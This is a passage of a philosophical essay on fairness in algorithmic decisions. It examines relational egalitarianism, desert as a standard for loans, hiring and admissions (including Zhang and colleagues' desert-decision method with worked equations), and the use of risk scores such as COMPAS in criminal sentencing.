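Anderson concluded that luck egalitarians had misunderstood the point of equality. She and others defend *relational egalitarianism*, the view that equality means people relating to one another as equals, not having equal shares. The opposites of equality in this sense are domination, exclusion and contempt. Relational egalitarians still care about distribution, because destitute people are easy to dominate, but they do not think every difference in luck calls for correction. Anderson also objected that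 officials who sort the deserving from the imprudent have to make intrusive and demeaning judgments about how people live. A model that required information about why someone stopped working would be open to the same objection, and it could be applied to many more people.

Suppose two cities use identical software to decide which claims for housing support to investigate for fraud. The scores are calibrated within groups, the error rates are equal, and the investigations are equally unpleasant. In the first city, claimants can see their scores, an official must give them reasons, and their representatives helped decide which data the software uses. In the second, the software is secret and the officials are accountable to nobody. The cities get the same result on every fairness measure. A relational egalitarian would say that only the first city treats claimants as fellow citizens to whom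 it owes an explanation.

Someone who thinks in terms of distribution could reply that a right to reasons is just another good, which the second city fails to provide. But the second city could hardly correct the problem by distributing that good more evenly among claimants, since none of them has it. The inequality is between the claimants and the people who run the system. Fairness measures do not capture this inequality because they compare the people whom a system judges with one another, and the data do not include officials.

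Binns raises a related concern that research on fair machine learning mostly takes for granted the decision-maker's right to decide. Even if a bank made the correct assumptions about past discrimination and applied them honestly, people could still ask why a bank should settle such questions for them. Binns suggests that in some cases the right response may be not to use a model.

Relations among the people a system judges can also matter. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) criticises standard measures for treating individuals as isolated data points, although many systems act on networks. A social network that recommends new contacts, for example, can concentrate attention on people who already have plenty of it and further marginalise others. Ferrara proposes changing how opportunities flow through the network, which would make visibility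 more equal. Relational egalitarians would welcome that, but would also ask who controls the recommendations and whether marginalised people have any way to change them.

Such demands are harder to audit than an error rate. An inspector would have to read the appeals procedure, find out how often officials overturn the software's recommendations, and check whether the city applies similar scrutiny to wealthier people, such as homeowners who claim tax relief. Inspectors have no agreed scale for combining the answers, and reasonable ones might disagree about how much explanation a claimant is owed.

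## Desert as a standard for decisions

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari leave open which feature should be the justifier for a decision. Outside philosophy, the most popular candidate is desert. People say that a hard-working employee deserves a raise, or that a reliable borrower deserves a loan. Miller's *In Defence of Desert* cites experiments in which people who divided money among others tended to give more to those who had performed better at a task. Philosophers are more suspicious of desert, partly because most who write about justice start with a presumption in favour of equality.

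If desert is the right standard for justifying unequal outcomes, unequal acceptance rates are unfair only when they depart from what people deserve, and a fair model would predict who deserves a loan or a job. This assumes that applicants can deserve a loan or a job before they have repaid the loan or done the job, and that past records can show who deserves them.

### The form of a desert claim

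A desert claim links a person, a treatment and a fact about the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* writes it as "S deserves M in virtue of B". The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose 1970 work shaped the modern debate, called B the *desert base*. If a student deserves a high grade because she did excellent work, the desert base is her excellent work.

Feinberg held that a desert base, the reason a person deserves something, must be a fact about that person. This requirement excludes less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives an example: if punishing an innocent man would have good consequences, that is a fact about him, but nobody thinks it makes him deserve punishment. Many philosophers therefore add that people must be responsible for their desert bases. But diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food seem to deserve compensation,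 even though they are not responsible for being ill.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) lists three common desert bases for sharing the gains of joint work: contribution, effort and sacrifice. People can be equal in effort but not in contribution. Miller imagines two people who try equally hard to rescue a cat from a tree, where the agile one succeeds and the clumsy one fails. The philosopher G. A. Cohen insisted that the cat's owner must thank both equally, and Miller disagreed. Developers who train a model on performance records in effect adopt Miller's view, whether or not they have considered the question, because the records show results and not effort.

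Desert differs from *entitlement*, which depends on the rules of an institution. A racing driver who is about to win but crashes on debris is not entitled to the prize, though one could reasonably think he deserved it. If a bank promises a loan to everyone who earns more than 30,000, those people are entitled to one, even if they have cheated other lenders. Feinberg held that desert is a reason to treat someone in a certain way, which other reasons can outweigh, while entitlement is a right.

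*Merit* is harder to separate from desert because the words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. Miller uses "merit" for a person's admirable qualities and "desert" for cases in which the person is responsible for a result. In his usage, a man can merit admiration for his natural good looks but cannot deserve it. Selecting people by desert therefore takes more information than selecting by merit, since an employer would also have to know how applicants acquired their abilities.

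Need is usually a separate principle from desert, although people often mix the two. In a study by Scott and Bornstein that Miller describes, participants decided how a warehouse should divide supplies between two workers who differed in need and productivity. Even when the supplies were prescription medicine in a flood emergency, 14.8% of participants divided them by desert alone, giving the more productive worker twice the medicine he needed and the other worker half of what he needed. Another 29.7% weighed both desert and need. Miller finds the idea of letting desert affect medical aid somewhat repugnant, but suggests that desert could set a threshold for some benefits, with need deciding how much each person above it receives. For example, a welfare office might require claimants to be available for work but ignore how hard they had worked in the past.

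### Whether a prediction can be a desert base

Suppose a bank predicts that a woman who has never borrowed before would repay a loan. On the standard view, desert depends on past and present facts, so she does not yet deserve the loan as a borrower. James Rachels wrote that what people deserve always depends on what they have done. Franzen (2025) defends a similar view in *Desert and Equality*, that people deserve goods because they have done good.

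Schmidtz (2008), in *How to Deserve*, argues that this leaves out a common kind of desert. A new employee who receives a surprisingly good offer may vow to work hard to deserve it, and nobody tells her that it is too late. Similarly, two students might receive scholarships through a clerical error. One studies hard, while the other parties for a year and is expelled for cheating. Only the first seems to have deserved the scholarship, although neither had done anything to earn it beforehand. Schmidtz concludes that desert is sometimes *promissory*: a person receives an opportunity and then comes to deserve it by making good use of it.

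Schmidtz also makes the bolder claim that a candidate can deserve a chance before using it, because of what she will do if she gets it. Peter Celello objects that if someone deserves something now, some fact about her now must make it so, and a future performance is not such a fact. Schmidtz can largely avoid the objection because his claim rests on the candidate's present character. Salt is soluble before anyone puts it in water, and a candidate may likewise already be someone who would do the job well. Miller similarly holds that the candidate who deserves a job is normally the one who would do it best, and that past performance matters only as evidence of present qualities.

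So the first-time borrower may deserve the loan because she is reliable, but not because of her score. Two equally reliable applicants can get different scores because they live in different postcodes. A prediction is at most evidence of a desert base, and some accurate predictions are poor evidence. If a borrower defaults because her employer closes, Schmidtz would not hold the default against her, since it was not her fault. But a model trained on the bank's data to predict defaults treats it exactly like a default caused by recklessness.

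Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, translates desert into a fairness measure that requires people whose traits result from the same amount of work to receive positive predictions at the same rate, whatever their group. A parole board might then compare prisoners with the same number of prior convictions but ignore their parents' education, even if parental education predicts reoffending very accurately. Leben treats equal opportunity, which compares people who actually have the desirable outcome, as the broadest version of this idea. Kuppler and colleagues argue that measures of this kind apply only when an institution allocates something by deservingness. An agency that gives support to the jobseekers in greatest hardship has no reason to use them.

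A candidate may also deserve a job without the employer owing it to her. *The Duty to Hire on Merit* distinguishes arguments that the most qualified candidate has a claim to the job from arguments that employers owe it to others, such as clients and existing staff, to hire on merit. According to a review of *Justice and the Meritocratic State* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thomas Mulligan holds that people deserve jobs and income on the basis of their merits. *Should the Best Qualified Be Appointed?* denies that the best qualified have a claim to the job and offers a luck egalitarian account of hiring. Carey, in *Justice in Hiring*, argues that employers should often hold a lottery among all sufficiently qualified candidates, because each has an equal claim to meaningful work. The disagreement affects whether a false negative wrongs the candidate. An employer who overlooks the best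 candidate wrongs her if she has a claim to the job, but if only clients have a claim to hiring on merit, nobody has a complaint about merit when the employer hires someone just as good.

### The desert decision

Most debiasing methods train a model to predict recorded decisions or outcomes while meeting a fairness constraint. If the records are unfair, the model is trained on the wrong target. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, propose changing the target. They assume that each person has a *desert decision*, the decision the person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody observes this decision, and the recorded decision is a biased measurement of it.

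Recovering a quantity from biased measurements normally requires knowing something about the bias. Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions, in which "disadvantaged" refers to the group that historically faced discrimination.

- Among people with the same relevant characteristics, what they deserve does not depend on their group.
- Bias runs in one direction. Decision-makers sometimes reject disadvantaged people who deserve acceptance and accept advantaged people who do not, but never the reverse. They also don't reject every disadvantaged applicant or accept every advantaged one.
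- Some additional feature, such as the quality of an application, helps to predict what people deserve but does not affect how strongly the bias operates.

Let t be the share of applicants of a given quality who deserve acceptance. Discrimination, a, is the share of deserving disadvantaged applicants whom the decision-maker rejects. Favouritism, b, is the share of undeserving advantaged applicants whom the decision-maker accepts. The observed acceptance rates are then

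disadvantaged group: t × (1 − a)

advantaged group: b + t × (1 − b).

Take two levels of quality, with deserved rates of 0.4 and 0.6, discrimination of 0.25 and favouritism of 0.1.

| | Deserved rate | Observed, disadvantaged | Observed, advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.46 |
| Higher quality | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 |

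An auditor sees only the last two columns. But two levels of quality and two groups give four equations, and there are only four unknowns: two deserved rates, a and b. Write D for the disadvantaged group's observed rates and A for the advantaged group's, with subscripts for lower and higher quality. The deserved rate at either level is the disadvantaged group's observed rate at that level multiplied by

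(A_high − A_low) / [D_high × (1 − A_low) − D_low × (1 − A_high)].

Here that is 0.18 / (0.45 × 0.54 − 0.30 × 0.36) = 0.18/0.135 = 4/3. Multiplying 0.30 and 0.45 by 4/3 gives back 0.4 and 0.6.

This works because discrimination lowers both of the disadvantaged group's acceptance rates by the same proportion, so the deserved acceptance rates have the same ratio, 0.30 to 0.45. Favouritism likewise lowers both of the advantaged group's rejection rates by the same proportion, so the deserved rejection rates have the ratio 0.54 to 0.36, and only one pair of deserved rates fits both ratios.

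The equations also allow a partial check of the assumptions. At each quality level, the advantaged group's observed rate must be at least as high as the disadvantaged group's, and higher quality must move both groups' rates in the same direction. If the data break either rule, at least one assumption is false, although obeying both rules does not show that the assumptions are true.

### Simulation and résumés

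Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they could set the deserved decisions themselves. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen deserving person above a randomly chosen undeserving one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for 4,000 simulated people when all three assumptions hold.

| Method | Predicting the deserved decision | Predicting the recorded decision |
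|---|---|---|
| Desert decision | 0.820 | 0.606 |
| Label debiasing | 0.795 | 0.676 |
| Leaving out group membership | 0.766 | 0.628 |
| Removing the causal effect of group | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| No adjustment | 0.603 | 0.772 |

The unadjusted model predicts the biased records best and what people deserve worst. A company that judged its models by how well they matched past decisions would therefore choose the least fair one. Part of the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy against the wrong target. However, simply leaving out group membership achieves three quarters of the new method's improvement, and label debiasing, an earlier method by Jiang and Nachum that also treats records as biased, comes close to matching it. The simulation also favours the new method, because Zhang and colleagues generated the data to fit its assumptions. When they let the bias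 run in the other direction 10% of the time, the method still ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.803, but its 95% confidence intervals for the amount of unfairness contained the true value only 84% of the time.

They then turned to a famous field experiment, published in 2004, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in newspapers. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave each résumé a Black-sounding or white-sounding name at random, and made some of the résumés stronger by adding experience, honours or skills. Across the 4,870 résumés, employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

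Zhang and colleagues used résumé quality as the additional feature and estimated that 1.6% of the employers' decisions differed from the deserved ones (95% confidence interval 0.85% to 2.4%). This is half the callback gap of 3.2 percentage points. The equations make it exactly half whenever names are random, half the résumés have each kind of name and bias runs in one direction. The estimate therefore carries the same information as the gap and gives little independent support to the method.

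That figure combines favouritism and discrimination. Favouritism towards white-sounding names was close to zero for almost everyone. Discrimination was also near zero for many résumés, but for about 100 to 200 of them it was around 0.6, meaning that employers passed over roughly 60% of the deserving Black-named applicants of that kind. Nearly all of these résumés were for jobs as sales representatives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact leave more room for discrimination. This is plausible, but they found the cluster by searching the results and did not predict it. An unadjusted model would reject 65% of the Black-named applicants whom the desert-decision method would call back.

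Résumé quality may not meet the third assumption. Zhang and colleagues argue that it cannot affect employers' bias because the researchers' quality label does not appear on the résumé, but the extra honours and skills do. If the label still predicts what applicants deserve after the analysis accounts for the listed details, it presumably does so through something else on the page that employers can see and might respond to differently depending on the applicant's name.

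### Desert or non-discrimination

Zhang and colleagues admit that their first assumption is not enough to define desert. Deciding who gets a job by coin flip would satisfy it, because the result does not depend on race, but winning a coin flip does not make someone deserve the job. Their third assumption rules out a pure coin flip, because the quality of an application would not help predict the result.

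It does not rule out arbitrary rules that are less random. Suppose the additional feature in the worked example is whether an applicant plays golf. Employers like golfers and, without racial bias, would accept 60% of them and 40% of everyone else. If racial bias is equally strong against golfers and non-golfers, the observed rates are the same as before, and the formula again returns 0.4 and 0.6. All three assumptions hold, but the result reflects employers' taste for golf, not what anyone deserves. The formula gives the decision that employers would have made without group bias, whatever their other reasons.

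For the same reason, the method cannot detect unfairness that affects both groups. Under the two equations, the deserved rate always lies between the groups' observed rates. If a bank wrongly turns away half the reliable borrowers in every group, the deserved rate will reflect the bank's excessive caution.

The arguments for the first assumption also suggest that it is really about discrimination. Zhang and colleagues support it by quoting an American court, which asked whether an employer would have treated an employee the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else had been the same. Their main example of a desert decision is a bank that applies its own lending rule faithfully. In Feinberg's terms, this gives applicants what they are entitled to, which is what they deserve only if the rule is a good one. The résumé experiment is an even clearer case, because its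 applicants did not exist. They had no efforts or abilities on which desert could be based, so the experiment can show whether employers treated the résumés equally but not what the applicants deserved.

Another problem is that real qualifications may reflect unequal chances. Suppose that poor schools leave only 30% of the disadvantaged group with higher-quality applications, compared with 70% of the advantaged group. An unbiased employer who applied the deserved rates in the example would accept 46% of the disadvantaged group and 54% of the advantaged group. Anyone who bases desert on effort, and judges effort as Roemer does, would object that equally good applications do not show equal desert.

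Zhang and colleagues allow for this objection by letting the decision-maker specify how much more one group deserves than another at the same level of quality. If a company decides that disadvantaged applicants deserve to be accepted ten percentage points more often, the same observed rates imply deserved rates of 0.44 and 0.66 for the disadvantaged group and 0.34 and 0.56 for the advantaged group. Estimated discrimination then rises from 25% to about 32%, and estimated favouritism from 10% to about 18%. No one can tell from the data whether the correct figure is ten points or zero. The method is a promising way to estimate discrimination where its assumptions are credible, but its users have to decide for themselves what each group deserves.

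### Principal fairness and meritocratic fairness

*Principal fairness*, which Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang proposed in 2023, requires that people whom a decision would affect in the same way have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group. It does not assume that there is a correct decision for each person. Suppose an agency offers job training to two groups of 100 people. In each group, 50 would find work only with training and 50 would find work anyway. The agency trains half of each group, which satisfies statistical parity. But in the first group it trains 40 people who need the training and 10 who do not, and in the second it trains 10 who need it and 40 who do not. The training therefore gets 40 people into work in the first group and only 10 in the second. This violates principal fairness, because people who need the training have an 80% chance of receiving it in the first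 group and a 20% chance in the second.

Principal fairness resembles Schmidtz's idea of deserving a chance, because both consider what a candidate would do if hired. But not every fact of this kind is a desert base. For example, someone who would find work only with training may have a strong need for it without having done anything to deserve it. An agency also can't observe a person's type, because it never sees what would have happened to the same person under the other decision, so principal fairness depends on untestable assumptions too.

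*Meritocratic fairness*, which Matthew Joseph and colleagues proposed in 2016, requires that an algorithm never give a worse candidate a higher chance of selection than a better one, even while it is still learning who is better. Suppose a lender estimates from its data so far that one applicant has a 60% to 80% chance of repaying and another a 55% to 75% chance. Because the ranges overlap, the lender must give both the same chance of a loan. It may prefer the first applicant only when further data separate the ranges. This rule protects people the lender knows little about, though it also slows learning. But "better" means more valuable to the institution, so Kasy's objection to measures that accept the decision-maker's goals applies here too.

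A process can select fairly on merit at every step and still produce lasting inequality. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) model a college that admits students from two groups of equal size over many generations. Each person is either well qualified or not, and the college admits the well qualified first, treating both groups identically. Admitted students are very likely to be well qualified in the next generation, and rejected students are much less likely to be.

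In this model the groups are equal on average over the long run, but chance sometimes makes them unequal, especially when the groups are small and places are scarce. If the college has places for a tenth of the population and each group has about ten members, nearly all the well-qualified people can at some point come from one group.

Pokharel and colleagues then add a small advantage, such as better connections, for rejected members of whichever group is ahead, and this makes the gap permanent. When the college has places for 30% of the population and admitted students have a 90% chance of becoming well qualified, raising those rejected members' chances by 15 percentage points is enough to leave the other group with no well-qualified members and no places. A three-point increase produces a smaller but lasting gap. This happens even though the groups were identical at the start and the college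 never passes over a better candidate for a worse one. The model is deliberately simple, and real groups rarely start out identical, but it shows that even when selection is fair in each generation, the eventual winners may owe their position only to an ancestor's luck.

### Luck and unknowable effort

John Rawls made a more general argument from luck. Nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they were born into, and even the willingness to make an effort depends on "happy family and social circumstances". If the things that make people deserving are themselves undeserved, it seems that nobody can deserve very much.

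Schmidtz replies that this sets an impossible standard, requiring people to deserve everything that led up to their actions, back to the Big Bang. Nobody applies that standard elsewhere. The Grand Canyon deserves its reputation although it did nothing to deserve being formed. Everyone is lucky to some degree, but only someone who is *merely* lucky, and has contributed no effort or excellence, is undeserving. Schmidtz accepts that this does not refute the sceptic, who can still choose to deny that anyone deserves anything. Miller similarly argues that Usain Bolt deserved a gold medal for running 100 metres in 9.69 seconds, and that nobody needs to ask how much of that came from good genes. Miller's *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert* objects that Rawls's reasons for rejecting desert are unclear and appear at points to rest on contestable claims.

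These replies make a good case that people can deserve things despite their luck, but they do less to justify comparing people who had different starts. Bolt's rivals ran the same distance as he did, whereas Michael Boylan describes two people who start jigsaw puzzles at different points. One receives a puzzle that is already 80% complete and finishes it. The other starts from nothing and completes 80%. A model that predicts who finishes puzzles would score the first person higher, even though that person did a quarter as much. Defenders of desert can agree that this is a mistake, but to correct it they need to know where each person started.

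The other common objection is that nobody can know what people deserve. David Hume thought people judge others' merit too unreliably, and their own too generously, for merit to govern the distribution of property. An employer cannot tell how much of a performance came from effort and how much from talent or luck, and trying to find out would require the kind of intrusive judgments Anderson objected to.

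Miller answers that institutions usually reward what people achieve rather than what they intended, because achievements are visible. A school can give one prize for the best work and another for the most improvement, but Miller regards such cases as exceptional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another reply, that desert should be used only in small settings where people know one another. A teacher may know which pupils have tried hard, but a lender does not know this about its millions of customers. This reply therefore helps very little with the systems that most need a standard of fairness.

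Statistical methods partly solve the problem, since they can estimate how many people deserve something without examining anyone's life. In the worked example, 100 disadvantaged applicants have higher-quality applications. The employer accepts 45, but according to the formula 60 deserve acceptance, so 15 of the 55 rejected applicants have a legitimate complaint. The formula cannot identify those 15, because all 100 applicants look the same in the data and have the same estimated chance, 0.6, of deserving acceptance. An employer who accepted everyone with a chance above one half would take all 100, including 40 who do not deserve it, and would reject every applicant with a lower-quality application, although 40% of them deserve acceptance.

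## Desert and risk scores in punishment

Desert is easier to apply to punishment than to jobs or loans, because a crime is an obvious desert base. A court that sentences a burglar knows what the burglar did and can ask what punishment that deserves. A risk score instead estimates how likely the burglar is to offend again.

Retributivists hold that punishment must respond to a past wrong. According to *positive retributivism*, wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to their crimes, and this is itself a reason to punish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) illustrates the view with a rapist who can't offend again because of an illness. Even if a court could send him to a tropical island and deter others by posting fake prison videos online, many people would still think he should get something worse.

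*Negative retributivism* treats desert only as a limit on punishment. Courts may not punish the innocent, or punish the guilty out of proportion to their crimes, but guilt alone is no reason to punish. The reason must be some benefit, such as deterrence or *incapacitation*, which means keeping dangerous people where they cannot offend.

According to *limiting retributivism*, desert is too imprecise to determine an exact sentence. Nobody can show that a burglary deserves exactly five years in prison and not six, though fifty would clearly be too many. On this view, a court should set a range of acceptable sentences and choose within it on other grounds, including risk. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, says that sentencing tools have generally followed this theory. *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (Slobogin 2011) reports that the American Law Institute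 has also recommended it.

### Equal blame, unequal sentences

Suppose two men commit a burglary together and are equally to blame, but one has a 25% chance of reoffending and the other a 75% chance. In the University of Virginia's *States Return to Considering Recidivism Risk in Sentencing, Law Professor Says*, the law professor John Monahan gives two examples of a sentencing range set by blame, a narrow one of four to five years and a broad one of two to ten. If the court moves each man up the range in proportion to his risk, their sentences are 4.25 and 4.75 years under the narrow range, and four and eight years under the broad one.

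| | Range of 4 to 5 years | Range of 2 to 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% risk | 4.25 years | 4 years |
| 75% risk | 4.75 years | 8 years |

With the broad range, the second man serves four years more than his partner for the same crime. This can happen even if the tool has equal error rates for Black and white defendants, since both men may be white. Perfect prediction would double the gap. If the court knew that the first man would never reoffend and the second certainly would, the broad range would give them two years and ten. The COMPAS dispute was about who is harmed by wrong predictions, but the complaint about unequal sentences for the same crime applies to correct predictions as well.

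The seriousness of the complaint depends on the theory. Someone who thinks each crime deserves one precise punishment must object to at least one of the sentences. A limiting retributivist can reply that both sentences are within the range, so neither man gets more than he deserves. But people who cannot say what punishment burglary deserves can still see that two equally guilty burglars deserve the same punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more troubling case, in which a robber who seems likely to reoffend gets a longer sentence than a murderer who seems harmless. The encyclopedia suggests that such comparisons may leave courts little freedom, however vague the absolute limits are. If so, only something like the narrow range is defensible, and risk can change a sentence by months but not years.

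Lewis (2022), in *Risk-Based Sentencing and the Principles of Punishment*, accepts limiting retributivism but rejects sentencing by risk. Nobody knows exactly what offenders deserve, so existing guidelines cannot guarantee that a sentence is within the deserved range, and Lewis thinks judges should strongly prefer punishing too little to punishing too much. Lewis also argues that social and economic disadvantage reduces a person's liability to punishment for most crimes, so shorter sentences should go first to the least advantaged, who also tend to be the most likely to reoffend. Sentencing by risk would do nearly the opposite. Lewis's approach gives desert more weight, but some of the resulting harm would fall on future victims, and anyone who allows prevention to count within the deserved range has to take that harm into account.

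### Scoring people on facts they did not choose

COMPAS has 137 questions, and many are about things a defendant did not choose. *Interview Questions*, a COMPAS form that Livingston County, New York, printed in 2024, asks whether a parent was "ever sent to jail or prison", how many of the person's friends have ever been arrested, whether there are gangs in the neighbourhood, and how often the person has had barely enough money to get by.

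Not all of these questions affect the risk scores. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) assigns the questions about family and neighbourhood to "needs" scales, which are meant for planning supervision and treatment. It lists three components of the general reoffending score: criminal history, problems with work and education, and drug problems. It is less clear about friends, because it also describes criminal associates as a main factor in that score. So the common complaint that COMPAS raises people's risk scores because a parent went to prison may be mistaken, although a judge who saw the full assessment could still hold the parent's imprisonment against them.

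Age is a clearer example. In a guide for practitioners, Northpointe (2011) describes a man of 51 with five past arrests for violence or weapons, the first at 33. His violence score is 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and his first arrest had been at 16, he would score 8 with the same record of violence. Younger people commit more violence, so the higher score may be a good prediction. But nobody chooses their age, and youth is usually a reason to blame an offender less. The guide also explains that the violence score leaves out the current offence because it does not help to predict violence in general, but for a retributivist that offence is the reason for the sentence.

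Many critics object to such questions because the answers correlate with race. That is a separate objection, and a tool can be open to either one without the other. If parents of every race were equally likely to go to prison, a question about parents would not disadvantage any race, but a defendant could still get a longer sentence because of what his father did. Conversely, if members of one race more often chose to commit some offence, counting past convictions for it would affect them more without penalising anyone for something they did not choose. Debiasing by race can remove the correlation, but the tool would still count a parent's conduct against the defendant.

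In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Dancy (2026) makes the related point that inequality is only part of what is at stake for the person being punished. People have reason to want punishment to depend on how they act when they have real options, meaning options they know about and have the resources to pursue. This standard is demanding, since moving out of a neighbourhood with gangs, for example, is a real option only for someone who can afford the rent elsewhere.

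### Jorgensen on the individual in criminal law

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) starts from the complaint that risk tools judge people by what others did and so violate the right to be treated as an individual. No debiasing can remove this complaint, but it is not obvious what the right protects.

The right in question cannot simply be a right to personalised treatment, since a tool with many variables can tailor sentences very finely. The philosopher Antony Duff suggests a right to be presumed law-abiding until one's own conduct shows otherwise. That explains why police should not detain someone on the basis of statistics, but a convicted burglar has already lost the presumption, so Duff's version would allow risk scores at sentencing. Jorgensen instead proposes a right to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of law. Lower crime is a benefit,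 but other people's crimes do not justify imposing extra burdens on someone who merely resembles them. An institution that uses a feature to predict crime must therefore meet three conditions.

- *Control*: people can decide whether they have the feature, and law-abiding people have a real chance of avoiding it.
- *Transparency*: the public knows about the use of the feature and understands it well enough to criticise or reform it.
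- *Burdens*: if some people cannot avoid an extra cost, the practice must benefit those same people by more than it costs them.

The conditions exclude age, race and sex. They also exclude signs of disadvantage, such as postcode, income, education and friends' arrests, because using these would further burden people who have already had less than their fair share.

One objection to transparency is that criminals will avoid the published features and keep offending. Jorgensen replies that this matters only when a feature is loosely connected to the crime. If the police announce that they watch for large purchases of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into explosives, a would-be bomber who stops buying it to avoid attention will also find it harder to build a bomb.

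Jorgensen doubts that the remaining features would predict street crime well enough to be worth using. Predicting fraud and wage theft is more promising, because each offence has more victims and most suspects can bear some extra scrutiny.

The conditions seem to suit investigations better than sentencing. Suppose a man leaves a dull job, knowing that a published risk formula counts unemployment and that he could easily find other work. Giving him a longer sentence because he is unemployed appears to satisfy both control and transparency. Jorgensen would exclude choices central to a person's autonomy, such as whether to marry, but leaving a dull job is hardly one of those. Yet leaving a job is not a crime, and a retributivist would say that it cannot justify any prison time.

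### Sabera on predictive punishment

In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera (2025) objects that Jorgensen's control condition, by asking which predictors a court may use, assumes that a court may add punishment because of a prediction. Sabera follows Eidelson in basing the right to be treated as an individual on autonomy. Courts must treat a person's past choices as the person's own, and must recognise that even someone with violent desires can reflect on them and hold back. Sabera concludes that criminal courts must therefore punish people only for what they have done. Negative retributivism satisfies that requirement best, because it makes guilt necessary for punishment and requires the punishment to be proportionate. Predictive punishment is incompatible with negative retributivism, because a court that adds punishment on the basis of a risk score is punishing the person for something they have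 not done.

The last step omits a premise. Negative retributivism forbids punishment above a limit, and below that limit it relies on benefits such as incapacitation to justify punishing anyone. If eight years is within the limit for burglary, the theory allows a judge to choose eight years over four because of risk. Sabera accepts that the theory permits forward-looking aims. The argument therefore succeeds against sentences that exceed the limit, but below it Sabera needs the further premise that equally serious crimes must receive equal punishments. That premise is plausible, and the case of the two burglars supports it, but a negative retributivist can consistently reject it.

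Sabera also objects that using prediction for fraud but not for violence would treat the less serious crime more harshly. This is a fair criticism of longer sentences for fraudsters with high scores, which Jorgensen does not clearly rule out. It is weaker against using a model to choose which companies to audit, since an audit is not a punishment.

Many legal systems detain dangerous people to prevent harm, which seems to conflict with Sabera's view. Sabera allows such detention in rare cases, when a person's own actions show that they pose a grave threat, and notes that preparing an armed robbery is often itself a crime. But Sabera suggests that posing a grave threat can be "a form of desert", which stretches the idea of desert too far. A person with a dangerous infection may pose a grave threat and deserve nothing bad. It would be simpler to say that preventive detention needs a justification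 other than desert.

### Decisions that are not punishments

Defenders of risk tools point out that prevention is a legitimate aim and that criminal justice cannot avoid prediction. Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, observes that almost every decision in the process, from detention before trial to parole, requires a prediction. Slobogin (2024) argues that good tools could in theory keep many people of every ethnicity out of jail and shorten sentences for low-risk offenders, though most American states would first have to change their sentencing laws.

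Without tools, judges and officials make these predictions themselves, and the CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020) describes such unstructured assessments as not particularly accurate. Tools may not be much better. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid that Jorgensen describes, untrained volunteers who read seven facts about each defendant were right about 68% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. But the volunteers worked from a short written list, so the result does not show that judges do as well in a busy courtroom. Accuracy also does not answer the desert objection, and if a high score cannot justify four extra years, a judge's hunch cannot justify them either.

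The objection is strongest when a prediction raises a sentence above what the crime deserves. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020) describes rules in Virginia that allowed judges to increase the sentences of high-risk sex offenders as much as threefold. If the range of deserved sentences for a crime included both three years and nine, desert would hardly limit punishment.

Virginia also used a risk tool to divert the lowest-risk 25% of offenders from prison. Although this looks much better because nobody's sentence goes up, a court could describe the gap between the burglars' sentences of four and eight years as either a discount or an extra penalty, and which is right depends on what the burglary deserves. If it deserves eight years, the court has been lenient to one man, but if it deserves four, the court has punished the other for a crime he has not committed. Leniency can also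 be unfair, as Jorgensen warns, because low scores go mostly to people without the marks of disadvantage.

Similarly, a parole board that keeps a prisoner inside does not exceed the deserved limit if the prisoner deserved the full sentence. The prisoner can still complain if an equally guilty person is released five years earlier because of an unchosen fact. The complaint is more serious where legislators set long maximum terms expecting boards to release most people early, since the full term may then be more than the crime deserves.

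Bail is different because the defendant has not been convicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines punishment as deliberate hardship imposed in response to an act, preferably to express condemnation. Detention before trial is supposed to secure a court appearance or prevent a crime, so it isn't meant as punishment, and the objection that it exceeds what the defendant deserves does not strictly apply. But jail is just as unpleasant when it isn't meant as punishment, and someone who has not been found guilty has a stronger claim to freedom than a convicted burglar. The state therefore has to show that detention is necessary and that its burdens are fairly shared. Northpointe's scale for missed court dates counts past failures to appear, but also whether a defendant has a telephone and how often they have moved. If a defendant has no telephone, the court could remind them of the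 date another way, which would usually be cheaper than jail and would not penalise them for being poor.

The desert objection does not apply to a voluntary offer of help. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Northpointe originally developed COMPAS to support case planning and management, not sentencing. For that purpose, circumstances a person did not choose are often the most useful to know. A caseworker who knows that a client's parents were in prison and that the client can't pay the rent has a better idea of what to offer, and the client does not have to deserve the help. But if a court makes a treatment programme compulsory and jails people who drop out, a high score can again lead to prison, and two equally guilty people may face different risks of being jailed.

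## Different rules of justice for different goods

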